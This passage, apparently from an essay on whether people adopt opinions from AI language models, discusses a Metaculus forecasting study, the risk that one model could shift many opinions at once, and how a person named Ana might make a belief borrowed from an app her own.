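How often this happens is unclear. Guingrich and colleagues define terms and propose research questions but report no measurements. Spiro looked for the models' influence on forecasts at Metaculus, a forecasting website, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The forecasts moved towards what the models predicted, but mostly because both were closer to the eventual truth. After allowing for that, Spiro found no clear effect.

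That is weak reassurance, because the study had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The site's combined forecasts were also much more accurate than the models', so its users had little reason to defer to a model. Someone who knows nothing about traffic policy has more reason to defer to one.

People have always taken opinions from one another, and many of Ana's came from her parents. Guingrich and colleagues think a model differs from a person who passes on a belief because the model generates and frames the claim itself, but a newspaper columnist does that too. Their point about scale is more persuasive. Millions of people consult a handful of models, so a change to one model could move many people's opinions in the same direction, whereas columnists usually disagree with one another.

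Ana can still make a borrowed belief her own. She may find the argument about cleaner air convincing, check it and keep the belief, even if that argument didn't produce the model's answer. She would then have a better reason for the view than whatever produced the answer. One test is whether she can respond when Ben asks how the city would replace its parking fees. If she can only read him the app's reply, she is still relying on the model for part of the view.
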